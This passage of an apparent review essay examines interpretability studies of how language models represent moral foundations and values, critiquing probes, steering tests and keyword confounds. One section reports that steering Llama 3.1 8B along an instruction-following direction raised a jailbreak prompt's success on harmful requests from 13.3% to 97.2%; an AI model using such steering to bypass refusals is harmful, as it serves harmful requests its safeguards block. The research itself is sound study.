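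In the OLMo-2 model with about 1 billion parameters, the average cosine between two foundations was 0.26 in a middle layer. To see what this means, suppose each direction w consists of a part s that all six share and a part u of its own, where s and all the u's have length 1 and are at right angles to one another:

w = √0.26 s + √0.74 u

The cosine between any two directions is then √0.26 × √0.26 = 0.26. So roughly a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all the foundations, and the rest is specific to its own foundation.

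This rules out collapse, and the fact that every cosine was positive is evidence against isolation. Reblitz-Richardson calls the result integration. But the definition of integration also requires a pattern that reflects known relationships among the foundations, and an average cosine can't show such a pattern.

### The choice of neutral sentences

A positive average could also come from the way a researcher builds the directions. Suppose several concepts have nothing to do with one another, and the researcher contrasts each of them with the same neutral sentences. Let the concepts' average activations be c₁, c₂ and so on, and the neutral average n, all of length 1 and at right angles. The directions are

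d₁ = c₁ − n and d₂ = c₂ − n

Their dot product is n · n = 1, because every other term is zero. Each direction has length √2, so the cosine is 1/2. The two concepts are unrelated, and the similarity comes entirely from n.

Reblitz-Richardson showed the same effect in a real model with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. When all six shared one pool of 40 neutral statements, the average cosine was 0.53, twice the 0.26 for the moral concepts. When each concept had matched twins, as in the moral pairs, it was 0.013. The non-moral probes were just as accurate as the moral ones, so the 0.013 doesn't come from probes that failed to learn. A general contrast between loaded and neutral text therefore doesn't explain the 0.26 for morality.

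The same arithmetic affects the work of Yu and colleagues, who subtracted one social-norm average from all five foundations. Their five directions probably share a component that points away from the social-norm vignettes, regardless of what the foundations have in common. This shared component doesn't matter when they compare two foundations, because they contrast those directly, but it could matter when they steer with the directions or look for features that resemble them.

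### The predicted grouping

Neither study recovered the split into individualizing and binding foundations. The table compares their results, with distances in the first column of figures and cosines in the second. A small distance means that two foundations are hard to tell apart.

| | Separation in the 14 models | Cosine in OLMo-2 1B, at layers 7 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | 0.06 to 0.27, small in every model | 0.33 and 0.42, the highest of all 15 pairs |
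| Fairness | Closer to authority than to care in 12 models | 0.29 and 0.28 with authority, 0.26 and 0.25 with care |
| Sanctity | Far from the other four in 12 models | 0.24 and 0.22 on average with the other five |
| Care | Apart from the others in most models | 0.23 and 0.21 on average with the other five |

The two studies agree more than their different methods would suggest. Loyalty and authority are close, as the theory predicts. But fairness is closer to authority than to care, and sanctity is far from loyalty and authority, the two foundations it should be near. Yu and colleagues describe most of their models as having care on one side, sanctity on another, and fairness, loyalty and authority together in the middle. Care and sanctity also have the lowest average cosines in OLMo-2 1B.

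Reblitz-Richardson emphasizes a different pattern, in which clustering the directions paired care with sanctity in 10 of the 16 layers. The published cosines give this pairing little support. Care and sanctity have a cosine of 0.23 at layer 7 and 0.20 at layer 15, both below the average for all pairs. The clustering procedure may pair them mainly because the other foundations have already merged.

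Liberty counts as an individualizing foundation, but at layer 7 its direction was most similar to those of authority and loyalty (0.32 each). One likely reason is that sentences about oppression usually involve somebody in authority, so liberty and authority share a subject even though they express opposing values. We would expect this similarity if concept trees follow from co-occurrence.

To test the predicted grouping, Reblitz-Richardson compared the average cosine within the two groups with the average between them. At layer 7 these were nearly equal, at 0.265 and 0.260. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of 1/10 in a permutation test, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The actual p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, and the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. These results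 count against a strong grouping, but the test could easily have missed a weak one.

Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the activations of the moral sentences in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model without using the labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the foundations on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best layer scored 0.032. So although a probe trained on the labels can find the foundations easily, they are not the main way in which moral sentences differ inside the model. The clusters presumably reflect something more prominent, such as the sentences' setting or style.

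These results don't refute the theory as an account of people. Yu and colleagues cite cross-cultural research that also did not find the two groups in every society. They attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance. That can't be the whole explanation, because fairness is also closer to authority than to care in OLMo-2 1B, which was not trained as an assistant.

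### Sparse autoencoders and instruction tuning

A direction for care may combine several narrower things, such as physical injury, grief and bullying. To separate them, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + b

Each d is a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the dictionary has about 131,000 features, but only 64 are active for any one token. Researchers hope that a feature used so rarely will stand for one recognizable thing.

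At every fourth layer, Yu and colleagues took the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to each foundation's direction. They collected the web passages that activated each feature most and asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to describe the pattern and to assign a foundation only if the evidence was strong. Five people checked these descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

Some features fit their foundation well. In Llama, features near the care direction respond to descriptions of atrocities and to efforts against online child abuse, and features near authority respond to official guidelines and hierarchies of roles. Others are hard to regard as moral. One of Llama's authority features responds to job titles containing the word "assistant", one of its fairness features to the grading of medical evidence, and one of Qwen's care features to low-calorie food. The researchers could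 not confidently assign any feature to loyalty in any of the four models, which they attribute to their sample of 50,000 documents.

A feature can also look moral because of a single word, as Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) found in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They looked for features that distinguish moral from neutral prompts, using prompts that end in "is morally". In each of 14 dictionaries, when the prompt ended in "morally", the features they found were 70% to 99% as active for descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, as for moral ones. The features were almost inactive for moral phrases without that word. The vignettes of Yu and colleagues don't end this way, so their features may not have this problem.

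Instruction tuning seemed to change which foundations had well-matched features. Loyalty and fairness matched individual features best in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while care and sanctity did in the instruction-tuned version. Part of this shift may come from the dictionaries rather than from a change in Llama's values, because other researchers had trained the two versions' dictionaries on different text and with different rules for which features may be active.

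The separation scores on Reddit posts avoid this difficulty, and instruction tuning did not affect them consistently across models. Tuning raised the score for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and the score for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but lowered all five scores in Qwen2.5 7B. A higher care score means only that the model's activations distinguish care posts from others more clearly, so it doesn't show that care has more weight in the model's decisions.

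The shared moral component doesn't depend on instruction tuning. Reblitz-Richardson tracked OLMo-2 1B through early pretraining. The average cosine similarity between the foundations' directions was 0.06 at the start, peaked at 0.34 after about 5,000 steps, and fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

### Steering in 68 of 70 cases

To test whether the directions affect a model's answers, Yu and colleagues added each one to the activations while the model rated items from a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They used seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the typical size of the activations, and fitted a line to the change in the score for the matching foundation. A layer passed if the line sloped upwards and accounted for at least 90% of the variance. At least one layer passed in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering at these strengths lowered the models'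 scores on a standard test of general knowledge only slightly, by at most 2.25 percentage points.

This criterion is easier to meet than it sounds. A score that responds smoothly to steering usually changes almost linearly when the changes are small, and a random direction would raise the score at some layers and lower it at others. With dozens of layers to choose from, a random direction might often pass too, and Yu and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. The criterion also covers only the score for the steered foundation, so a direction that made the model agree with every item would pass.

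The differences between foundations are more informative. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.239 for care but only 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Steering with the ten closest features instead raised the slope to 0.301 for loyalty and 0.234 for authority. Yu and colleagues suggest that because obedience and helpfulness are so much a part of an assistant's normal behaviour, subtracting the social-norm average removes most of them from the direction, while the features preserve them. This explanation is plausible but untested. The model also lost more of its general knowledge when steered with features, about 3.4 points at full strength.

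A better test used questions from outside the theory. Yu and colleagues built a direction from authority to care, steered models along it, and had them answer a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. If the direction represents a shift from authority to care, scores for universalism and benevolence should rise, and scores for tradition and conformity should fall. Including two broader scores that combine such values, 64 of 84 changes (76%) had the predicted sign. The 84 results aren't independent, since the broader scores overlap with the narrower ones, but 76% is clearly more than half. Steering was also predicted to make answers to a question about political views more liberal, but it did so in only 4 of 14 models, and several instruction-tuned models' answers didn't change at all.

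Reblitz-Richardson also steered the larger OLMo-2 model and found that each direction affected its own foundation more than the others. These checks again did not compare against random directions, and the largest effects came at steering strengths far outside the model's normal range, so Reblitz-Richardson treats them as preliminary.

### Emotional content and other norms

Most moral sentences are also emotional. Someone who reads about a man mocking a cancer patient learns that he did wrong, but probably also feels disgust or pity. The paired neutral sentence, about the same man waiting for a bus, prompts neither reaction nor moral judgment. The quarter that the six foundation directions share could therefore represent emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson names as the main open question. Sentiment was one of the six non-moral concepts, but a single sentiment probe among five unrelated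 ones can't show whether several emotional concepts would share a component.

The missing control would use several kinds of emotional but non-moral sentences, such as ones about bereavement, stage fright or a lottery win, each paired with a matched neutral sentence. If the directions for these kinds of sentences had an average cosine near 0.26, the shared component would probably have little to do with morality. Researchers can build directions for emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) derived some from probes and used them to steer a model's writing. Three raters then judged the tone, and none of them rated any text from the negative condition as positive or any from the positive condition as negative.

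Emotion also appears to affect models' moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added positive or negative emotions to descriptions of situations, and the models' ratings of moral acceptability changed in most cases. Positive emotions typically raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Only one of the human annotators showed that full pattern. People seemed to treat a negative emotion partly as context that could excuse an action.

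Yu and colleagues checked the emotional tone of their vignettes with VADER, a program that scores sentiment mainly from individual words. On a scale from −1 to 1, the social-norm vignettes averaged 0.01, care −0.07, authority −0.19 and loyalty 0.21. The vocabulary of the foundation vignettes is therefore not consistently more negative than that of the social-norm vignettes. But scoring individual words is a crude way to measure feeling, because an unpleasant scene can contain cheerful words, such as "laughing" in the scene where the girl laughs at another student.

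Besides emotion, the shared component could represent evaluation of any kind. Liga and colleagues tested this in 14 open models with pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators who did not know the purpose of the study confirmed what kind of standard each pair involved.

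Liga and colleagues first looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied the output of one head at a time from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one and measured how far the verdict moved. They had already picked out ten heads in each model that seemed to specialize in morality. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect for moral phrases as for the other standards. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

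Liga and colleagues subtracted the average activation for unacceptable phrases from the average for acceptable ones, once using moral pairs and once using pairs judged by other standards. The two directions were similar, with a cosine between 0.72 and 0.94 depending on the model. Adding the non-moral direction made the models' verdicts more favourable on every kind of phrase, including moral ones. This resembles the confusion between kinds of good that Cho and colleagues found, though here the models could tell the standards apart. When prompted to say what a phrase was "a matter of", the models gave the annotators' standard as their most probable answer 81% to 92% of the time.

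Information specific to morality had only a small effect on the models' verdicts. Liga and colleagues removed a direction associated with moral words such as "ethics" from eight of the smaller models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11%, and weakened the other preferences less or not at all.

One of their extra tests comes close to the missing control for emotion. They wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody has done anything wrong, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect for these pairs as for phrases that judge someone's conduct. This doesn't settle what the OLMo directions share, because heads are different from probe directions and the models are different too. But it makes it more likely that much of what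 the directions share is a general sense of things going well or badly for people.

### How the estimate changes the direction

The direction found for a moral foundation such as care depends on the method and the texts. At the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the directions for different foundations was 0.22 when Reblitz-Richardson used probe weights and 0.41 with the difference of means. A probe is trained to separate the sentences of one foundation from their twins, while a difference of means retains more of what all moral sentences have in common. The two methods' directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only about 0.7. A third method, principal component analysis of the differences within pairs, produced directions that hardly worked as classifiers.

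Changing the texts alters the directions even more. Reblitz-Richardson derived a second set of directions for OLMo-2 7B from 30 published vignettes, five per foundation, and compared them with the first set. The cosine between the two care directions was 0.19. It was 0.07 for authority and no higher than 0.21 for any foundation. All six cosines are above chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02 in size. But with the same method, different foundations within the original texts had an average cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer. The care direction from one set of texts therefore resembled the fairness or loyalty directions from that set more than it resembled the care direction from the other set.

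With only five vignettes, much of the disagreement could be noise. Reblitz-Richardson nevertheless counts the vignettes as a replication, because the six new directions also had positive cosines with one another, averaging 0.42 to 0.62 depending on the layer. This is weak support, because the method contrasted every foundation with the same neutral sentences, which had given 0.53 even for tense, topic and other concepts without moral content.

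### What happens when foundations conflict

Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. A language model wrote 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences, which gave a dilemma direction for that pair.

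The next step was to measure how much of the dilemma direction lies in the plane containing the two foundations' directions. In three dimensions, let care be (1, 0, 0), authority (0, 1, 0), and the dilemma direction (0.245, 0.245, 0.938), which has length 1. The share of its squared length in the plane is 0.245² + 0.245² = 0.12, and care and authority contribute equally.

The real results were very similar. At the best layer for each pair, an average of 12% of the dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4.4% for planes of foundations that weren't involved. So the model represents a conflict between care and authority, for example, partly in terms of care and authority. The balance between a pair's two foundations, where 0.5 means they contribute equally, averaged 0.486 and was between 0.40 and 0.58 for 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception was fairness against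 sanctity, at 0.335, with sanctity contributing more.

The balance is only a rough measure because the foundation directions overlap, and the calculation counts the overlap toward whichever foundation comes first. With a cosine of 0.26 between the directions, an even mixture would score about 0.57 instead of 0.5, or higher if the calculation uses squares. An average of 0.486 is close enough to even, but small differences from 0.5 are not meaningful.

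Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment", and that the 88% outside the plane captures what is specific to the conflict. Both findings have a simpler explanation. The probe only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, and a sentence about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve pain mentions both protocol and pain. The wording alone would lead us to expect roughly equal contributions from the two foundations, whether or not the model represents any tension. Two care directions from different texts had a cosine of 0.19, so only about 4% of one lay along the other, and neither set of texts was about dilemmas. Differences in style and the small number of examples could therefore account for much of the 88%. Reblitz-Richardson found that style explains why dilemma directions form a cluster apart from the foundation directions.

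The probe also didn't have to learn how a dilemma should be resolved. A model that always sided with the nurse and one that always sided with the hospital could have identical dilemma directions, because both have to recognize the same two considerations. The lopsided result for fairness and sanctity may arise because descriptions of desecration are more vivid than descriptions of unequal treatment and so contribute more to the direction. It therefore doesn't show that the model would favor sanctity over fairness.

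## From abstract value descriptions to concrete situations

The care directions that Reblitz-Richardson derived from two different sets of texts hardly resembled each other, so a direction may depend heavily on the particular words in its source texts. One way to check is to test the model on stories that leave those words out. A model that represents loyalty as a concept should identify a loyal act in a story that never mentions loyalty much more reliably than a model that has only learned which words occur near "loyal".

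### A loyal act without the word

Consider two invented texts:

- Every Thursday for eleven years, Ines took the last bus to the prison with a bag of oranges. His brothers had stopped going after the first winter. When a reporter offered her four thousand pounds for the letters, she shut the door.
- Our loyalty scheme rewards faithful customers with a Devotion badge after ten visits. Loyal members can transfer their allegiance points to any rival shop.

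The story about Ines shows loyalty without using any loyalty words. Five of the 24 words in the shop's notice are loyalty words, but the notice doesn't describe anyone being loyal. If a text's loyalty score depends only on which words its own words usually appear with, the notice should score high and the story low, since most of the story's words are more closely associated with crime, transport and fruit. If the model represents the concept of loyalty, the story should score higher than the notice.

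The story may still contain indirect cues. Novels and newspapers often describe prison visits, and perhaps "loyal" often appears nearby. Changing the last clause to "she took the money" is a stricter test because it keeps nearly all the words but turns loyalty into betrayal. The score should fall sharply under a concept account and hardly at all under a word-counting account. This test works only if the score measures whether someone acts loyally. If it measures whether loyalty is relevant to the text, both endings should score high.

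Even a clear success would rule out only the simplest co-occurrence account. A model could have learned from many stories that people call someone like Ines loyal. That is also a pattern in text, but it connects the word to a kind of situation rather than to other words.

### Three capacities

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, ran a similar test on six open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. They divide the understanding of a value into three capacities:

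- Interpretation is telling abstract concepts apart, such as curiosity and obedience.
- Grounding is recognising a value in events, such as curiosity in children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it.
- Application is using a value to guide a choice, such as whether to search for treasure or go home.

The ten values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones, then a short interpretation of every sentence. It also scored each token in the interpretations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. In one example, "courage" got 6, "focused" 3 and "to" 0.

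Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict these scores from the activations:

score = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the activation for one token, w holds the learned weights and b is a constant. Each value's probe comes from the layer where probes worked best on descriptions not used in training, usually a middle layer. A text's score is the average over its tokens.

They then applied the same probes to new material without retraining them. For grounding, they ran them on narratives from GPT-4o, Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. For application, they had the models analyse stories in terms of human values and ran the probes on those analyses.

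### How well the probes transfer

The table shows how strongly each probe responded to texts about its own value. The lead is the matching probe's score minus the highest score among the other nine probes, divided by the matching probe's score. For example, in Qwen3-8B, narratives about patriotism scored 0.25 on the patriotism probe and 0.16 on the next highest probe, so the lead is 0.09/0.25 = 36%.

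| Text | Matching probe, average over values in Qwen3-8B | Average lead, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract descriptions | 0.31 | 21% to 30% |
| Narratives of events | 0.20 | 20% to 32% |
| The model's own analyses | 0.29 | 22% to 30% |

In Qwen3-8B, the matching probe scored highest for all ten values and all three kinds of text. Its lead was about as large for narratives as for descriptions, although the probes were trained only on descriptions. Three closed models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how relevant the values were to the narratives, and Zhang and colleagues report that these ratings agreed closely with the probe scores.

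The probes do not separate all the values cleanly. The cooperation probe scored descriptions of equality at 0.32, almost as high as the equality probe's 0.34. The average score fell by about a third from descriptions to narratives, then nearly recovered for the analyses. One likely reason for the recovery is that a model asked to analyse a story in terms of human values will name them, which brings back the vocabulary that the narratives use less.

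### Did the narratives avoid the value words?

The transfer test does not exclude the value words. The instructions for the training sentences required every sentence about a value to name it, so a probe could do well by detecting that name and its synonyms. In a published example, the courage probe scored "courage" at 5.9, "bravery" at 5.1 and "heroic" at 4.8. Recognising "bravery" takes more than memorising one word, but a list of the nearest neighbours of "courage" could also identify it.

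The stories were supposed to have an ambiguous relationship to the value, but the instructions didn't forbid naming it. In one story, a scientist's work was sustained "not by courage" but by ego. Another, about a failing power grid, contains the phrase "a system at rest". Zhang and colleagues describe no filter for such words and no comparison with a program that only counts words.

A few such words could account for the whole result. For the narratives in Qwen3-8B, the matching probe led the next best by an average of 0.063 points. Suppose a value's name scores 6 with its own probe and 0 with the others. A narrative that uses the name once in 100 tokens then gains 6/100 = 0.06, which is almost the whole lead. The published figures don't show how often this happened. A simple check would be to remove every narrative that contains the value's name or a synonym and score the rest again.

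*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes stronger controls for moral probes. One is to keep every sentence containing a particular word, such as "betray", out of the training data and test the probe on those sentences. Another is to swap words so that a superficial cue no longer correlates with the moral label. The paper relies mainly on a third method, in which both sentences of a pair contain the same morally loaded verb and differ only in words that carry little moral information by themselves. A classifier given only individual words reached an accuracy of about 0.63 on such pairs, where chance is 0.5. The probes' accuracy was 0.20 to 0.28 higher than that of the word-only classifiers. This is better evidence that models combine words into a moral meaning, although it concerns right and wrong in general rather than separate values such as loyalty.

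Liga and colleagues removed a different cue, the word "morally" in the prompt. In eight of their smaller models, they estimated at each layer which words the model was likely to produce next. These estimates distinguished moral phrases from phrases about prudence, manners, taste or evidence, even when the prompt was only about whether something was good or bad, so the models didn't need the word "morally" to separate them. However, the phrases also had different subjects, and a crying child may suggest morality more than a tent does, regardless of the action described.

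### What steering changed

Zhang and colleagues also added each probe's direction to a model's activations while it read a text. They asked the model whether the text was related to the value or, for stories with a choice, what it would do. Steering upwards made the models more likely to judge a story relevant and to choose the action associated with the value. Steering downwards had the opposite effect. For abstract descriptions, the average probability of "relevant" stayed at about 50% at every steering strength.

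Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors that steering cannot easily move. But the models were already almost certain about nearly every description. The average was 50% because about half were clearly relevant and half clearly irrelevant. If steering raises the log-odds of "relevant" by 1, a probability of 50% becomes 73%, but 99% becomes only 99.6% and 1% becomes 2.7%. The grounding test left out the most clear-cut narratives, so the same steering could change the probabilities more there. A fair comparison would need abstract descriptions about which the models are unsure.

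Steering may have had different effects in different examples. In one, a baker adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders because his son is serving. Qwen3-8B's normal answer was that this was unrelated to patriotism, but under steering its answer was that the gesture expressed patriotism, so its interpretation of the story seems to have changed. Steering also produced a "yes" for the story of the scientist driven by ego, but the model's explanation was that the text mentions courage and contrasts it with ego. In this case, steering seems to have given more weight to the word "courage".

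The choices come closer to behaviour. In one story, the reader has promised to help a friend prepare for a job interview when a manager asks them to stay for a client meeting. Llama 3 8B normally chose the meeting, and steering towards integrity made it choose to keep the promise. However, the instructions for writing these stories made option A reflect the value, so a direction that only favoured the answer "A" would also pass the test, just as one that favoured "yes" would pass the test with narratives. Swapping the options, or steering with the direction for an unrelated value, would show how much of the effect is specific to the value being tested.

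### Default and prompted values

For each of Schwartz's ten values, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* derives one vector from a model's default answers and another from its answers when instructed to prioritise the value, for example with "You value Stimulation". The researchers collected both sets of answers using 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators 91.5% of the time.

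They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then took the difference at each layer between the mean for answers that express the value and the mean for answers that do not. The default answers give what they call the intrinsic vector, where "intrinsic" means only that no instruction asked for the value. The instructed answers give the prompted vector.

The vectors may also capture differences in topic. In the published example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value is about getting a higher salary, while the contrasting answer is about no longer judging oneself by one's productivity. If answers to career questions usually favour achievement, the achievement vector will partly represent careers.

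### Separating the shared and unique parts

The researchers used two methods to separate what the vectors share from what is particular to each. The first removes from one vector everything that points along the other:

remainder = v_int − [(v_int · v_prompt) / (v_prompt · v_prompt)] v_prompt

Suppose the intrinsic vector is (4, 2) and the prompted one is (4, −2). Their dot product is 16 − 4 = 12, and the prompted vector's dot product with itself is 20. The remainder is (4, 2) − (12/20) × (4, −2) = (4, 2) − 0.6 × (4, −2) = (1.6, 3.2), which is at a right angle to the prompted vector.

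The second method, singular value decomposition, finds the axis that the two vectors have most in common and a perpendicular axis for their difference. In the example, the shared axis is horizontal and the other is vertical, with the intrinsic-unique direction pointing up and the prompted-unique direction pointing down. The two unique directions are always opposite because two vectors span only a plane, and the shared axis takes up one of its two dimensions. The remainder (1.6, 3.2) still has a horizontal part, so steering with it may keep some of the shared effect.

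The table shows how much steering raised Qwen2.5 7B's scores for the target value, averaged over the ten values and five languages. The questionnaire is Schwartz's. In the free-answer version, GPT-4o scored the model's written replies.

| Vector added | Questionnaire, six-point scale | Free answers, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Remainder of the intrinsic vector | +0.47 | +0.48 |
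| Remainder of the prompted vector | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap weakened both vectors, which suggests that much of their effect comes from what they share. Similarly, amplifying neurons aligned with the shared axis raised the questionnaire score by 1.44, compared with 0.39 for intrinsic-unique neurons and 0.86 for prompted-unique ones.

The prompted remainder kept 73% of its vector's effect on the questionnaire, and the researchers conclude that the prompted vector contains extra information that makes it better for steering. In free answers, though, both remainders kept about half of the effect, so the extra strength may reflect how a model fills in a questionnaire more than how it expresses a value.

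### Variety and obedience

Steering with the part unique to the intrinsic vector produces more varied answers than steering with the part unique to the prompted vector. The share of distinct word pairs in the answers was 0.40 with the intrinsic part and 0.20 with the prompted part. For achievement, the prompted vector raises the probability of words such as "success" and "goals", while the intrinsic vector raises that of more general words such as "project" and "development". Automated descriptions of the neurons fit this pattern. Intrinsic-unique neurons for achievement often responded to text about people working on projects or overcoming setbacks, even when it did not mention achievement, while prompted-unique neurons responded mostly to definitions and keywords.

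The part unique to the prompted vector is closely related to following instructions. When the researchers subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one, the ten differences resembled one another, with an average cosine of 0.476, although the values are very different. They then steered models along the average difference while using a prompt designed to make them answer harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt's success rate on one set of requests rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. Steering along the same direction also improved compliance with instructions about grammatical gender in translation.

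A value direction built from instructed answers can therefore capture a good deal of instruction-following along with the value. If a researcher steers with a prompted "benevolence" vector and the answers become more benevolent, part of the effect may be greater compliance with whatever the prompt says.

### Vocabulary in the prompts and answers

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* includes more checks on vocabulary than *BACH-V* does. One test uses 2,973 dilemmas that GPT-4o was told to write without mentioning the value. Steering with either vector still made the answers express the value more. The value's name in the question therefore can't be the cause, but steering can still introduce the vocabulary in the answer. The judging model was told to look at intentions and behaviour instead of keywords, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

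The researchers also applied vectors from English answers to a questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. In Qwen2.5 7B, both vectors raised the average score in all four languages, so their effect doesn't depend on English spelling. It could still depend on the value's name, since a model may represent "success" and its translations similarly. The remainder of the prompted vector for achievement made a Russian word for success more probable. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the intrinsic vector raised the English score but lowered the scores in the other four languages.

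The most direct check replaced the instructions with descriptions that avoid the value's name and usual keywords. For achievement, the model read that it tends to seek out difficult tasks and set itself demanding objectives. The figures suggest that this restored more of the variety in the answers than the slight recovery the researchers describe. The share of distinct three-word sequences was 0.531 with the original prompted steering, 0.626 with the new descriptions and 0.637 with intrinsic steering, so the new descriptions closed about 90% of the gap. Much of the repetition therefore seems to come from the vocabulary of the original prompts.

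A second measure, how widely a vector spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, supports their reading. The new descriptions raised it only from 0.141 to 0.159, far below the intrinsic vector's 0.313. So even without keywords in the prompt, the vector still favoured a narrow set of words. But the check measured only variety, and the researchers don't report whether the new vectors were as good at making answers express the value.

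### Recognising a value and giving it weight

Successful transfer is evidence that a model represents a value, but not that it holds that value. For example, a model that passed every test with Ines's story might still sell the letters.

The intrinsic vectors come from the model's default answers, but they do not record how often those answers expressed each value, because each vector is a difference between two averages. If 9,000 of a model's answers expressed benevolence and 300 expressed power, it would have an intrinsic vector for each. The counts would be a better measure of its default tendencies, though they would also depend on what people had asked.

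The size of a steering effect is no better as a measure of weight. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found that steering changed a value's score less when the score was already high, with correlations of −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. A small effect for benevolence can therefore mean that the model's answers were already benevolent. Zhang and colleagues also used different steering strengths for different values and models, so their effects aren't comparable across values.

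A probe can detect a value well without finding the direction that most affects the model's answers. Linear probes scored about 0.95 out of 1 at identifying value expression in the activations that gave the intrinsic and prompted vectors. Yet steering Qwen2.5 7B with the probes' weights raised scores by 1.72 for intrinsic values, while steering with the difference of means raised them by 2.41. Researchers need situations that force values to compete to learn what these scores don't show, which is the value the model would sacrifice for another. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses such situations to identify the model's priorities from its answers.

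## Comparing value representations with the model's choices

Evidence for a priority order has to come from cases where two values conflict. Suppose that in some model, the cosine similarity to "good" is 0.62 for "honesty" and 0.58 for "kindness". If the model chooses the kind answer in 70 of 100 dilemmas where the truth would hurt somebody, kindness ranks above honesty in its choices, even though "honesty" is closer to "good".

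These results don't contradict each other, because each cosine compares one value word with "good" and doesn't depend on what the model does when the two values conflict. "Honesty" may be slightly closer to "good" because people write about "good, honest work", or because the model's representation of "good" partly captures something other than morality, such as correct grammar, which Cho and colleagues found mixed in with it. The balance between two moral foundations in a dilemma direction also doesn't show which one the model's choice will favor.

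For the test to be fair, the 70 choices have to vary in their stakes, because a forced choice shows the model's priority only at particular stakes. The model will easily choose kindness over honesty if all the lies are about haircuts, but it will probably choose honesty if they are about cancer test results.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* shows that the values a model favours vary with the setting. It compared ten models' answers to Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire with their answers to 1,440 questions in which two opposed values conflict. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a value, and the researchers centred the scores to compare the values' relative standing. Benevolence and tradition had higher relative scores in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models. Conformity had lower relative scores for nine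 models, and universalism for eight.

Part of this shift may come from the scenarios, because an answer about whether a town should keep an old festival will discuss tradition whatever the model's priorities are. The expressed priorities also changed with the instructions. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score rose above the neutral level when a prompt told the model to argue for that value's side, and fell below it when the model argued for the other side.

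### Sorting 140 statements

A Q-sort, a method from psychology, also forces trade-offs, because people have to sort statements into columns of fixed size. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 140 moral statements, on subjects such as promises, equal pay and care for the sick. Its nine columns ran from −4 for the lowest priority to +4 for the highest. Each end column holds only eight statements and the middle one holds 28, so someone who thinks more than eight statements matter greatly has to put some of them lower.

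Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements by hand. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families instead ranked all 140 statements, and a program placed the top eight in the +4 column, the next twelve in the +3 column, and so on. Each model produced ten rankings at each of two temperatures.

Zheng and colleagues grouped people who had sorted the statements similarly and named the three resulting viewpoints Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8), and Liberty & Accountability (5). Each viewpoint has a typical sort, and a statement's positions in the three typical sorts are its three coordinates. For a model, they derived three coordinates per statement from a principal component analysis of the model's ten sorts.

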